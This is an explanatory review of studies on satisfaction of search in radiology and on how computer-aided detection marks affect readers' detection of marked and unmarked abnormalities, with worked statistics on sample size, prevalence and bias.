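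A single cut-off may also be wrong in principle because, as *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out, different abnormalities take different amounts of time to recognize. Williams and Drew describe work by Cain and colleagues, who set the boundary from thousands of recorded laboratory searches and got about a quarter of the usual value. Cain's group also found little evidence of a natural break between recognition and decision errors. Their data fitted a model in which evidence builds up gradually while a person looks at something, until there is enough to decide.

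The scheme is even less reliable for CT. A radiologist who never opens the slices containing a nodule makes a search error, and so does one who opens them but looks at the other lung, though the two failures have little in common. Radiologists also differ in how they scroll. "Drillers" hold their gaze on one region and scroll quickly through the slices, while "scanners" move their eyes around each slice and scroll slowly. Drillers tend to make more recognition errors and scanners more search errors.

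Researchers have found fewer decision errors in CT than in chest X-rays. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, attributes this to CT showing nodules more clearly, which helps radiologists judge the ones they find. That is plausible, but the one-second dwell-time cut-off may also contribute. If a nodule is visible on six slices and a driller passes through them in half a second, the dwell time can't reach one second in a single pass, no matter how much the radiologist recognized.

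### Looking without noticing

Dwell time records where the eyes pointed, but a person can look straight at something without noticing it. Traffic researchers call this a "looked but failed to see" error, after drivers who look towards a pedestrian and pull out anyway. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, in *Errors in visual search*, stress that people also make this error with things they are trying to find. They cite an estimate that perhaps 70% of the cancers and other lesions that radiologists miss on mammograms are visible enough to attract their attention.

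Li and colleagues tested whether people who miss a visible target would miss it again. Twenty students searched for a letter T among Ls in 300 displays, each shown twice. If a person misses 10% of the targets each time and the misses are random, they should miss the same target both times in only 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1). If the missed targets are ones that person can never find, the figure should be close to 10%. With clear white letters on a plain grey background, the misses were almost entirely random. With letters of varying contrast on a noisy background, meant to look roughly like a mammogram, the students missed some targets consistently.

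This experiment ran online without eye tracking, so it can't show where the students were looking when they missed a T. It does show that a single miss is weak evidence about a person. A radiologist who overlooked the breast mass might have noticed it on another day, so any comparison of those who missed it with those who noticed it partly reflects chance.

### A denial does not prove that someone saw nothing

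Readers may also take in more than they report. In *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of six experienced radiologists and six people with no medical training as they searched 18 chest CTs. The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules. Their gaze stayed on missed nodules for 228 ms on average, compared with 175 ms at the same places on normal scans, and their pupils were larger. The untrained group showed no significant difference on either measure.

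DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that the radiologists detected the nodules without being conscious of them. The longer dwell suggests that the radiologists registered something about the nodules. It is harder to establish that they did so unconsciously, because a radiologist who briefly considers a spot and dismisses it wouldn't report it either. The groups were very small, and the pupil data were noisy. The untrained group showed a larger pupil difference than the radiologists, in the opposite direction, but it was not significant. The radiologists were also looking for nodules, so the result may not apply to unexpected objects such as a wire or a gorilla.

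Nartker and colleagues tested unexpected objects on a much larger scale, in five online experiments with more than 25,000 people who were not chosen for medical expertise. In the first, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared at one side of the display for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. When told there had been a line and asked which side it was on, 68 of the 107 (64%) chose correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. This would happen if about 27% of them knew the side and the rest guessed, but Nartker and colleagues think it more likely that awareness comes in degrees.

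They also measured how willing people are to say that they noticed something. For this, some people have to answer the question after a trial in which nothing unexpected appeared. In the last experiment, people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of a display while a coloured shape crossed it for five seconds. Of those who saw a display with the shape, 71% said they had noticed something unusual, and so did about 7% of those whose display had no shape. Signal detection theory, the theory behind the ROC curve, combines the two rates into a measure of bias:

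c = −½ [z(0.71) + z(0.073)] = −½ [0.55 − 1.45] = 0.45

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A value of zero means no bias, and a positive value means that people lean towards "no". They therefore used a strict threshold, perhaps because they doubted what they had seen or didn't want to seem distracted from the counting.

In that experiment, people who denied noticing the shape identified its colour and form slightly better than chance, but not its location. For form, the advantage was equivalent to getting about 55% right instead of 50%. This advantage can be detected only across the group, because each person contributed one critical trial and nobody can tell which individuals knew something and which guessed correctly. Nartker and colleagues lean towards thinking that people retain some conscious awareness of what they deny seeing, but they accept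 that the information behind these answers could be unconscious.

A faint impression that the radiologist never reports doesn't help the patient, but the bias against reporting it matters when interpreting experiments on AI marks. If 66% of readers without marks say they didn't see a tumour, and 80% of readers with marks say the same, the marks may have stopped some readers from seeing it or made them less willing to mention something they were unsure about. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give some readers in each group a final scan without the tumour. All 50 radiologists in the breast-mass experiment read a scan with the mass, so nobody knows how many would have answered "yes" without one.

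### How many readers does an experiment need?

Each reader contributes a single yes or no, which carries very little information. The number of readers needed in each group to compare two miss rates is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual two-sided 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With miss rates of 66% without marks and 80% with them, this gives:

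n = 7.84 × (0.2244 + 0.1600) / 0.14² ≈ 154

The experiment would need 308 radiologists in total, about six times as many as Williams and colleagues tested with the breast mass. If the marks raised the miss rate to 90%, 43 readers per group would be enough. If they raised it only to 73%, the experiment would need about 675 per group, because halving the difference between the groups' miss rates roughly quadruples the number of readers needed.

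With 50 readers per group, the chance of detecting a rise from 66% to 80% is about 36%, and with 25 per group it is about 20%. A small experiment that finds no effect of marks is therefore weak evidence that they have none. If it does find an effect, it will probably exaggerate it, because with 25 readers per group only an observed difference of about 24 percentage points or more would reach significance, well above the true difference of 14.

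Nartker and colleagues avoided the problem by recruiting thousands of people online, which is hardly possible with radiologists. Studies of unmarked targets avoid most of it, because readers already expect nodules and can search for them in many cases. Matsumoto and colleagues obtained 540 readings in each condition from three radiologists, though results from three people are weak evidence about radiologists in general. Studies of incidental findings avoid only part of the problem. Researchers can put a different finding in each of 20 scans and get 20 answers from every reader, but readers will be watching for more after they discover the first.

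## Do marks on one abnormality hide abnormalities of another kind?

There is no strong evidence that they do, but researchers have hardly tested it. The two closest experiments, both from the University of Iowa, used simulated marks on lung nodules. On X-ray film, readers detected other abnormalities slightly less well when the film contained a marked nodule, though unmarked nodules had a similar effect in earlier work. On CT, the marks did not measurably reduce detection. Readers in both experiments knew to look for other abnormalities, so these were less unexpected than the breast mass was for radiologists whose instructions mentioned only nodules.

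### A marked nodule on a chest X-ray

Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007), in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, tested whether ideal detection software would reduce satisfaction of search. They took 57 chest X-rays, half of which showed an abnormality, and added a simulated nodule to a copy of each. Sixteen readers read both versions.

Each film came with a response sheet that included a small print of the X-ray. If the film had an added nodule, a white dot on the print marked its position, and the dot was never wrong. The reader checked that area on the film and ticked a box to accept or reject the mark. The reader then described any other abnormalities, drew them on the print and rated each one from 1 (suspicious, but probably normal) to 4 (definitely abnormal). Readers were told to report only significant abnormalities and were warned against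 reporting too much.

The readers had the mark from the start and dealt with it first, so this was closer to concurrent reading than to second-reader use. The result may therefore not apply to second readers.

The ROC area for the other abnormalities was 0.68 without the nodule and 0.65 with it. The drop was significant at the 5% level, but only in a one-tailed test, which detects a change in only one direction. A two-tailed test would double the P value.

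Berbaum and colleagues then compared these readers with those in an earlier experiment, in which the added nodules had no marks. Readers with marks reported significantly more of the nodules (49 versus 43, P < .01), but the drop in accuracy for other abnormalities did not differ significantly between the experiments (P = .52). Readers with marks used a stricter threshold for reporting other abnormalities, a difference that just missed significance (P = .052). Berbaum and colleagues concluded that even perfect marks do not prevent satisfaction of search, and suggested that the stricter threshold may reflect less searching.

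### Were the marks to blame?

The drop from 0.68 to 0.65 can't show what the marks did, because in 2007 the mark and the nodule always appeared together.

| Film | 2007 experiment | Earlier experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Without an added nodule | No mark | No mark |
| With an added nodule | Always a mark | Never a mark |

To isolate the effect of the marks, researchers have to compare marked nodules with unmarked ones, which here means comparing two experiments. Any other difference between the experiments could hide an effect of the marks or be mistaken for one.

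The P value of .52 is also weak evidence that the marks made no difference. A drop of 0.03 that is significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed test with 16 readers has a standard error of roughly 0.015. If the earlier experiment was about as precise, the standard error of the difference between the two drops was:

√(0.015² + 0.015²) ≈ 0.021

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or ±0.04, which is larger than the drop. The marks could have doubled or eliminated the satisfaction-of-search effect, and this comparison would probably not have detected the change.

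The suggestion that readers searched less is even harder to confirm, because less searching and a stricter threshold produce nearly the same pattern of reports. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 abnormal and 100 normal films, reports 50 of the abnormalities and raises 20 false alarms. If the radiologist then skips a fifth of the places that might hold something suspicious, both numbers fall by a fifth, to 40 and 16. If the radiologist instead searches everywhere but requires more evidence before reporting, 40 correct reports would come with about 14 false alarms, according to the standard bell-curve model of the ROC. An experiment of this size could not distinguish 16 false alarms from 14.

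Berbaum and colleagues did not use an eye tracker in 2007. Eye tracking could have distinguished between the two explanations by recording how much of each image readers looked at, as Matsumoto and colleagues later did.

The marks were also unrealistically accurate. Real software marks some harmless spots, and checking them takes time and attention. Using perfect marks favors the software when testing whether it can reduce misses elsewhere, and is a poor way to measure how much harm it could do.

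### The same readers with and without marks

*Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* (Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues, 2013) avoided the comparison between experiments. Fifteen radiology residents and fellows read 51 chest CTs, 24 of which contained subtle nodules, both with and without other abnormalities present. The researchers then invited them back to reread the scans with other abnormalities, this time with simulated marks on the nodules.

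With the marks, the readers detected nodules sooner and much more accurately, and their accuracy for the other abnormalities did not fall. This fits the idea that software can free attention. The marks helped with a task that the readers did badly when they had to look for everything. The readers were much better at finding nodules in a session where the scans contained no other abnormalities.

The experiment is better evidence about the marks than the 2007 one, but it has two limitations. The readers had already seen the scans once without marks, so they may have remembered some of the other abnormalities, which could have hidden a harmful effect of the marks. The researchers also measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, so readers could have become more reluctant to report the other abnormalities without changing the result.

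*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* cites this experiment as a possible exception to the finding that detection software does not reduce satisfaction of search. The marks improved nodule detection, but Schartz and colleagues found no satisfaction of search on these scans for the marks to reduce. Readers detected the nodules about as well when other abnormalities were present as when they were not, perhaps because they missed so many nodules either way.

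### How satisfaction of search has changed

Newer experiments without any marks suggest that an extra nodule now affects radiologists differently than it did in the 1990s. In *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography* (2012), Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues gave 18 residents and fellows 70 chest CTs, half with subtle abnormalities. They added simulated nodules to one version of each scan. In one case, the aorta, the main artery from the heart, was too wide on slices 67 to 99, and the added nodule was on slices 121 to 127. The team then replaced many of the scans with ones showing more obvious abnormalities and tested 14 more readers.

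When a nodule was present, the readers missed more of the other abnormalities but also raised fewer false alarms. The ROC area did not change. The readers spent less time on slices without abnormalities, so Berbaum's team concluded that the nodule had led the readers to neglect other parts of the scan.

Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues repeated the X-ray experiment with digital images in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (2015). Twenty radiologists read 64 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. The other abnormalities included collapsed lungs, broken ribs, hernias and bulging arteries. The team also reanalysed the film experiments of 1990 and 2000 with similar methods. The table counts every report of an abnormality other than a nodule, however unsure the reader was.

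| X-rays | Abnormalities reported without the nodule | With the nodule | False alarms without the nodule | With the nodule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, 1990 and 2000 | 59.7% | 51.9% | 32.8% | 24.7% |
| Digital, 2015 | 46.7% | 39.5% | 17.4% | 11.6% |

In 2015, the nodule raised the miss rate for other abnormalities from 53% to 61% because it made the radiologists more reluctant to report anything, not because it made them worse at telling abnormal X-rays from normal ones. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%, they would have detected 32.9% of the abnormalities without the nodule and 32.6% with it (P = .93). In the film experiments, the nodule both reduced accuracy and made readers more reluctant, which the original analyses had not recognized.

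The 2015 team does not know why the effect on accuracy disappeared but suspects changes in radiologists' training and practice. Digital images have replaced film, and radiologists now use CT much more. Fatigue does not seem to bring the effect back. In *The impact of fatigue on satisfaction of search in chest radiography*, 20 radiologists read 64 chest images at or near the end of a working day. The nodule again tended to reduce both correct reports and false alarms, according to the review of subsequent search misses.

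Another possible explanation for the stricter threshold in 2007 is that radiologists were becoming more cautious over these years, which would have made the 2007 readers stricter than those in the earlier experiment with or without marks. Even on X-rays without an added nodule, the radiologists in 2015 raised about half as many false alarms as the film readers had, though the comparison is rough because the X-rays were not the same.

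### Did the readers search less?

The radiologists in the 2015 study spent about as long on each X-ray with the nodule as without it (P = .58). Berbaum and colleagues inferred that less searching did not explain the radiologists' reluctance to report.

That inference has a weakness that *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out in earlier work of this kind. Total time includes the time a reader spends examining and reporting the nodule. If that takes five seconds and the total stays the same, the rest of the image gets five seconds less. The CT experiments show that this can happen. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the nodule and 12 seconds less on the others, while the total hardly changed.

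A nodule on a flat X-ray doesn't have slices of its own, so researchers can't divide the time the same way. They have to time the report of the nodule separately or track the reader's eyes. The 2015 result is therefore good evidence that reporting changed, but weaker evidence that the search was as thorough as before.

### Why one finding might lead to missing another

Researchers have proposed several explanations for satisfaction of search, and each makes a different prediction about marks.

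Readers may stop looking once they have found an abnormality, an idea that dates from the 1960s. Early tests of it gave conflicting results. In one chest X-ray study, radiologists spent the same total time on images with one and two abnormalities. In another, they spent less time on images with two, but this difference is hard to interpret because they had a 30-second limit and ran out of time on more than 80% of the images.

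Hollingworth and colleagues separated search time from reporting time. They asked 60 people without medical training to find faint, half-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. The participants found 58% of the hard-to-see faces that appeared alone, but 48% of the same faces when an easy one was also present. When they missed a hard face, they searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was alone and 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy one. Participants who kept searching longer after finding an easy face tended to show less satisfaction of search.

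Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version of the task at a congress in Vienna. They found 69% of the hard faces when these appeared alone and 50% when an easy face was also present, and they too finished sooner after finding the easy one. The sample was less than half the size the researchers had calculated they needed, and the task tested detection of faces in forests, not tumours.

Stopping early was also partly sensible in this experiment. A hard face was present in 12 of the 36 scenes with an easy face (one in three) and in 12 of the 24 scenes without an easy face (one in two). Participants who noticed this would have had good reason to search longer when they had found nothing. Radiologists may make a similar judgement about how likely a second abnormality is. In other laboratory work, people who expected a second target kept searching for longer.

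If radiologists miss other abnormalities because they stop searching early, concurrent marks could make this worse by helping them find the nodule faster and feel finished sooner. A second reader's marks appear only after the radiologist's first search, so they would not shorten it and might even prompt another look at the scan.

Readers who have found one abnormality may search as thoroughly as before but want more evidence before reporting another. Marks would do harm if they strengthened this caution. Readers would still look at the missed abnormalities, so eye tracking would show normal dwell times on them. This explanation fits the 2015 X-ray results well, but it leaves unclear why a lung nodule should affect the evidence a radiologist wants for a broken rib.

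Once people have found one target, they may be tuned to look for others like it. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 possible targets, people missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first, and fewest when the two were identical. They still missed some identical targets, so this tuning can't fully explain why people miss second targets. If it affects readers of medical images, marks on nodules should make them better at spotting other small, round, white things and worse at spotting a widened aorta or a fluid-filled lung. Even a false mark could have this effect, because readers have to keep in mind what a nodule looks like to reject it.

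**Limited attention and memory.** The first finding may also occupy attention or working memory that the reader needs for the next one. In laboratory searches, people missed fewer second targets if the first disappeared once they had found it. A mark could help because the reader doesn't have to remember where the first finding is, or hurt because deciding whether to accept the mark takes attention.

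The explanations differ in what researchers would observe for abnormalities other than nodules if concurrent marks had an effect:

| Explanation | Correct reports | False alarms | Time searching the rest of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Fewer | Fewer | Shorter |
| Stricter threshold | Fewer | Fewer | Unchanged |
| Attention set for nodules | Fewer, mainly for things unlike nodules | Unclear | Not necessarily shorter |
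| Limited attention and memory | Fewer if marks take attention, more if they free it | Unclear | Not necessarily shorter |

Eye-tracking evidence from chest X-rays is mostly against early stopping. In one study, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, and a larger share of their misses were recognition errors when the image contained another abnormality. Early stopping is more plausible in CT, because readers have to scroll to see everything and spent less time on other slices. The cause may therefore depend on the type of image, and marks that do no harm on an X-ray could still lead readers to spend less time searching a CT scan.

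Radiologists reading abdominal X-rays showed more satisfaction of search when the images used a contrast agent, a dye that makes some structures stand out. The researchers suspected that the bright areas drew attention away from the rest of the image. A circle on a nodule also draws attention, but contrast changes the image much more. The finding therefore supports the concern that marks hide other abnormalities, without showing that marks have the same effect as contrast.

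### Studies with deep-learning tools

Researchers do not appear to have tested whether a deep-learning tool's marks change how well readers detect abnormalities the tool is not designed to mark. Some study designs cannot answer the question. In *The diagnostic performance and clinical value of deep learning-based nodule detection system*, eight readers searched 300 chest X-rays for nodules, and the researchers told them to ignore other findings. That isolates nodule detection, but a missed collapsed lung would not affect a reader's score. Researchers could answer the question with the same kind of study if they let readers report all findings and scored those other than nodules with the tool on and off.

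Other researchers have tested the software itself on findings it was not trained to detect. In *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, which covers X-rays from an emergency department, these findings included an enlarged heart, a hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest) and material left by surgery. Such tests show which abnormalities could go unmarked in practice, but not whether marks on other findings make a physician more likely to miss them.

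Newer tools check for more kinds of abnormality, so they leave fewer kinds unmarked. In *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, 24 physicians read chest X-rays with and without a tool that checks for many kinds. With the tool, their sensitivity rose from 75.7% to 85.6% and their specificity from 84.3% to 87.0%. A greater readiness to call X-rays abnormal cannot explain the gain, because it would have lowered specificity. These figures do not show how well physicians detected abnormalities that the tool doesn't cover. Physicians may also find it harder to remember what a tool leaves out when it covers more, and may wrongly take the absence of a mark as evidence that those abnormalities are absent too.

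## Are targets that the computer leaves unmarked missed more often?

In most experiments that compared reading with and without software, people using the software missed more of the targets it left unmarked. In a laboratory search for letters, people missed 19% of targets without software and 44% of the targets that simulated software had left unmarked. British mammogram readers using older CAD caught 21% of the cancers on images without any marks, while a separate group without CAD caught 46% of the same cancers.

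People nearly always miss unmarked targets more often than marked ones, but that may only mean marks help. Several studies of "over-reliance" on CAD have no condition without software, so they can't show whether marks do harm.

### Searching for a letter in visual noise

Trafton Drew, who led the gorilla experiment, also ran the best-known laboratory test, reported in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012). In it, 47 people without medical training searched for a letter T in visual noise, a grainy background that hides shapes. Simulated CAD marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors, which were similar shapes. An eye tracker recorded where people looked.

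In the first experiment, the target, a T, was hard to find. People detected 81% of targets without CAD. With CAD, they detected 97% of the marked targets but only 56% of the unmarked ones. In the second experiment, the targets were easy to find but hard to identify, and people did not miss unmarked targets significantly more often than they missed targets without CAD.

The difference between the experiments makes sense if marks mainly affect where people look. People inspect every possible target that stands out, marked or not. When targets don't stand out, finding them means searching the whole image, and people can shorten that search by relying on the marks. Medical images include both kinds of target. A faint nodule behind a rib is hard to find, while a breast mass can be obvious but hard to classify.

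The eye-tracking results only partly fit this account. Total search time did not change. In the first experiment, coverage of the image fell from 42.4% to 40.5% assuming a useful field of view 2.1° across, and did not fall assuming one of 5°. Even the 2.1° estimate gives a drop too small to explain the misses. If people found targets only in the areas they covered, and nothing else changed, that drop would reduce sensitivity from 81% to about 77%, but sensitivity fell to 56%.

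Overall coverage of the image may understate how much less people searched the unmarked areas, because it includes the marked areas that drew their gaze. *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reported that people spent much more time on marked areas and less on the rest. They may also have become stricter about calling an unmarked shape a T. According to Health Imaging's *Missing the mark*, Drew and colleagues concluded that CAD can "engender a sense of certainty", which could lead people both to search unmarked areas less and to judge unmarked shapes more strictly.

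### How many targets must the software mark?

Whether the marks help overall depends on how many targets they cover. In the first experiment, CAD marked three quarters of the targets, so overall sensitivity was:

0.75 × 97% + 0.25 × 56% ≈ 87%

This is higher than the 81% without CAD. Drew told AuntMinnie that the benefit for marked targets roughly balanced the loss for unmarked ones, leaving no net benefit. The sensitivities from this experiment, which don't account for false alarms, are more favourable. A gain of 16 percentage points on three quarters of the targets adds 12 points, and a loss of 25 points on the remaining quarter subtracts about 6, for a net gain of about 6 points.

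Suppose the software marks a share p of the targets and people detect marked and unmarked targets at the same rates as before. The marks then neither help nor harm sensitivity when:

97p + 56(1 − p) = 81

p = 25 / 41 ≈ 0.61

Software that marked fewer than about 61% of targets would lower overall sensitivity. If it marked 50%, people would detect 76.5% of the targets, and if it marked 90%, they would detect about 93%. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites clinical estimates of CAD accuracy from 57% to 85%, so the least accurate systems fall below the 61% threshold.

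The calculation is only an illustration, since people's reliance on the software probably changes with its quality. People who know that it often fails may search more carefully and detect more than 56% of the unmarked targets. But if it marks 95% of targets, people may trust it so much that they miss most of the remaining 5%, although overall sensitivity could still be higher than without the software.

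### Why rarity should make the cost larger

Most laboratory studies show people a target in half of the images, but in British breast screening about 0.86% of mammograms show a cancer (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017, *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*). Even without software, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe's group, people looked for a tool among overlapping objects and missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

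Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and they have two main explanations for it. People who rarely find anything give up each search sooner, and eye tracking has shown that they never looked at most of the targets they missed. They also want more evidence before they report a target, and in some experiments this happened without any loss in their ability to tell targets from other shapes.

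The effect also occurs in clinics, though it doesn't appear in every study. One team slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers into a screening service's normal work over six months, and trained readers missed 30% of the cancers. They missed fewer when cancers were common. Another study varied how often chest abnormalities appeared and found little change in the ROC area. Readers could still have missed more abnormalities when they were rare, because using a stricter threshold for reporting them wouldn't by itself change the ROC area.

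Software adds to the problem because an image without a mark is even less likely to contain a target. In one of Kunar and colleagues' experiments, a red box appeared on 80% of the images with a cancer (in the right place on 60%, in the wrong place on 20%) and on 24% of those without one. The chance that an image contained a cancer was therefore:

| | Cancer in half of the images | Cancer in 2% of the images |
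|---|---|---|
| Image with a box | 77% | 6.4% |
| Image without a box | 21% | 0.5% |

When cancers are common, one in five images without a box still has a cancer, so people have good reason to search all of them carefully. When cancers are rare, fewer than one in 180 of these images has one, and a person who therefore searches only briefly will be right almost every time but will miss many of the cancers that the software left unmarked. When cancers are rare, people also get few chances to discover that the software fails.

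### What happened when targets were rare

Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) tested the prediction with the letter task in *Worse in real life*. They asked 30 students to look for a T in four blocks of images, with and without CAD, and with a target in either 50% or 10% of the images. Students were much less likely to detect a target that the CAD had missed, and the drop in detection was larger when targets were rare. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, the team suggested that people who expect marks on most targets become stricter about judging anything unmarked to be a target.

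In a second experiment, 31 other students saw the software's assessment of a spot only after they had clicked on it. This version slightly improved performance when targets were rare, and the students did not miss more of the targets that the software had missed. Because they had to find suspicious spots themselves first, the software could not replace their search.

Kunar and colleagues used images closer to the real task. They pasted a cancer onto normal mammograms and trained people without medical experience to recognize it. In their first experiment, 24 people searched without software. In the second, another 24 searched with the red box, and the researchers told them it would probably highlight any cancer.

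| Image with a cancer | Missed when half of the images had one | Missed when 2% had one |
|---|---|---|
| No software in use | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Box on the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box somewhere else | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box | 1.7% | 25.8% |

When cancers were common, people missed very few under any condition. When cancers were rare, people missed 25.8% of those on images without a box, compared with the 10.2% that the first group missed without software, a statistically significant difference. Weighted by how often each kind of image appeared, the overall miss rate with software was about 11.5%. The boxes brought no overall benefit, even though they correctly marked 60% of the cancers.

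Boredom, rather than the boxes, may explain some of the difference. The second group searched 5,000 images in the rare-cancer condition, over five sessions, and the first group searched 1,000. People may miss more targets after looking at thousands of nearly identical images.

People also missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place than when there was no box. This suggests that boxes don't do harm mainly by pulling the gaze away, since a misplaced box would then have led people to miss more cancers. The result fits better with the odds in the earlier table, where a cancer is more likely if there is a box anywhere and very unlikely if there is none. Patterson and Kunar later replaced the box with a written message beside the mammogram, and people still relied on it too much, so the effect evidently doesn't require a bright mark on the image.

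### Searching for several kinds of mass

Everyone in these two experiments searched for the same cancer. Kunar and colleagues next used four cancers and four benign masses, which is closer to screening, but the results were harder to interpret. When masses were rare, people without software missed 20% of the cancers. A different group, using the software, missed 16% of the cancers on images without a box and 24% on images with a box in the wrong place. On these figures, the software caused few or no extra misses, and people using it did not miss significantly more cancers when masses were made rarer.

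However, the group with software was also much more willing to report a mass. On images without a mass, the group without software raised false alarms 13% of the time. The group with software did so 32% of the time when the image had no box and 47% when it had one. Participants answered only "present" or "absent" and didn't mark a location, so anyone who missed the cancer but answered "present" because of a box on healthy tissue got credit for finding it.

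A rough correction is to assume that people who overlook a cancer say "present" as often as they do for an image without one. The share of cancers they overlook is then the miss rate divided by one minus the false-alarm rate.

| Rare masses | Cancers missed | False alarms | Cancers overlooked, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software in use | 20.0% | 13.1% | 23% |
| No box | 16.3% | 32.2% | 24% |
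| Box somewhere else | 24.4% | 47.0% | 46% |

After the correction, a box in the wrong place doubles the share of overlooked cancers, while a missing box makes no difference. This is the reverse of the pattern with a single cancer. It suggests that, depending on the task, people can overlook cancers either because a mark draws their attention to the wrong place or because a mark is missing. The correction is crude because it assumes that people who are unsure guess at one fixed rate, which they don't.

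In a further experiment, half of the images contained masses and false-alarm rates were only 7% to 11%, so guessing matters less. People missed 15% of the cancers on images without a box and 18% of those on images with a box in the wrong place. The earlier group without software had missed 8.5% when masses were equally common. People using the software can therefore miss more unmarked targets even when targets are common. The evidence that rarity increases this effect comes mainly from the letter task and the search for a single cancer.

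Misplaced boxes also made people more likely to call a cancer they had found benign, which in a clinic can be as harmful as overlooking it. Across rare and common masses combined, people who detected a cancer correctly called it cancer about 73% of the time when there was no box, but 60% of the time when the box was elsewhere.

### Students, letters and marks shown from the start

The people in these experiments were not radiologists, and their targets were letters or cancers pasted into images. Patterson and Kunar defend such studies by arguing that experts and novices share the same basic mechanisms of visual search, and that radiologists are too scarce for experiments with thousands of images. The low-prevalence effect has been found in a screening clinic as well as in the laboratory. But students lack the knowledge of anatomy that guides a radiologist's search, and no patient is harmed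 if they get bored and stop paying attention.

Boredom can be a serious problem in these experiments. In the first experiment of *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), one of the 20 participants answered in less than a fifth of a second on 82.5% of the images in one condition. Kunar excluded that person and also removed 14.3% of the other participants' data because the answers were too fast or too slow.

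The marks in most of these experiments also appeared with the image, as in concurrent reading. They might do less harm in second-reader use. Kunar tested this in a second experiment with 20 people, who read 1,000 mammograms in each of two conditions. One mammogram in ten contained a cancer. In one condition, the boxes were visible from the start. In the other, people answered without the boxes, then saw them and answered again.

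People missed 29% of cancers overall when the boxes were visible from the start and 21% when they appeared later, with about as many false alarms either way. Delaying the boxes helped when a box was in the wrong place, but did not measurably help when a cancer had no box. It also led people to miss more of the correctly marked cancers, 11% compared with 6% without the delay. Kunar suggests that people who had already decided were slower to accept evidence against their decision.

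Using the computer as a second reader may not have made people search more thoroughly. They took 1.25 seconds on average to give their first answer and about half a second to give their second, so they hardly searched again after seeing the boxes. Kunar thinks they more likely trusted a box to have found something they had missed. An answer of "present" counted as a detection even if the box was in the wrong place. After such an answer, a clinic would at least call the woman back, but it would test the wrong part of her breast.

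Participants in this experiment had software in both conditions, so it shows that timing matters but not whether either condition was worse than no software. They also knew that the boxes would appear. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image in their first search when they expected CAD afterwards than when they had no CAD. Du-Crow's team calls this a "safety net" effect. Matsumoto and colleagues expect that using software as a second reader will preserve a radiologist's habitual search, but it can do so only if the radiologist searches as though no marks will follow.

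### Expert readers with older CAD

The main evidence on professionals comes from a British project originally designed to study a different question. In a trial with 50 mammogram readers and 180 cases, computer-aided detection (CAD) did not significantly change sensitivity or specificity. The software had correctly marked most of the cancers, so the trial included only about 16 that it had missed. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, assembled a new set of cases in which the software had missed far more cancers.

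The set contained mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly. For 11 others it had marked only the wrong places, and for the remaining 9 it had marked nothing. Twenty readers from the trial read the set with CAD and decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. These readers caught so few cancers that the researchers wondered whether the cases were too hard and gave the same films to 19 other readers without CAD.

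| Cases | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked | 8% | 13% |
| No cancer, no marks | 6% | 12% |

Six experienced readers later looked at the films again, knowing where each cancer was, and Alberdi and colleagues concluded from their answers that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. With those six cancers excluded, readers recalled 33% of the cancers on unmarked images with CAD and 54% without it. The difference was still highly significant, but it was based on only five cancers.

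The readers with CAD also recalled fewer women in every row, including those with correctly marked cancers and those without cancer. This looks like a stricter threshold, and the standard bell-curve model can estimate how much of the difference it could explain. If the readers without CAD became strict enough to recall 6% instead of 12% of the healthy women whose images had no marks, their recall rate for cancers on unmarked images would fall from 46% to about 32%. That is a little over half of the drop to 21%. For cancers with marks only elsewhere, the same calculation gives a recall rate of 55%, close to the observed 53%.

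It is unclear whether CAD made these readers strict or whether they were already strict. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. A difference between the groups could account for some of the gap in every row, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap was largest for cancers without marks.

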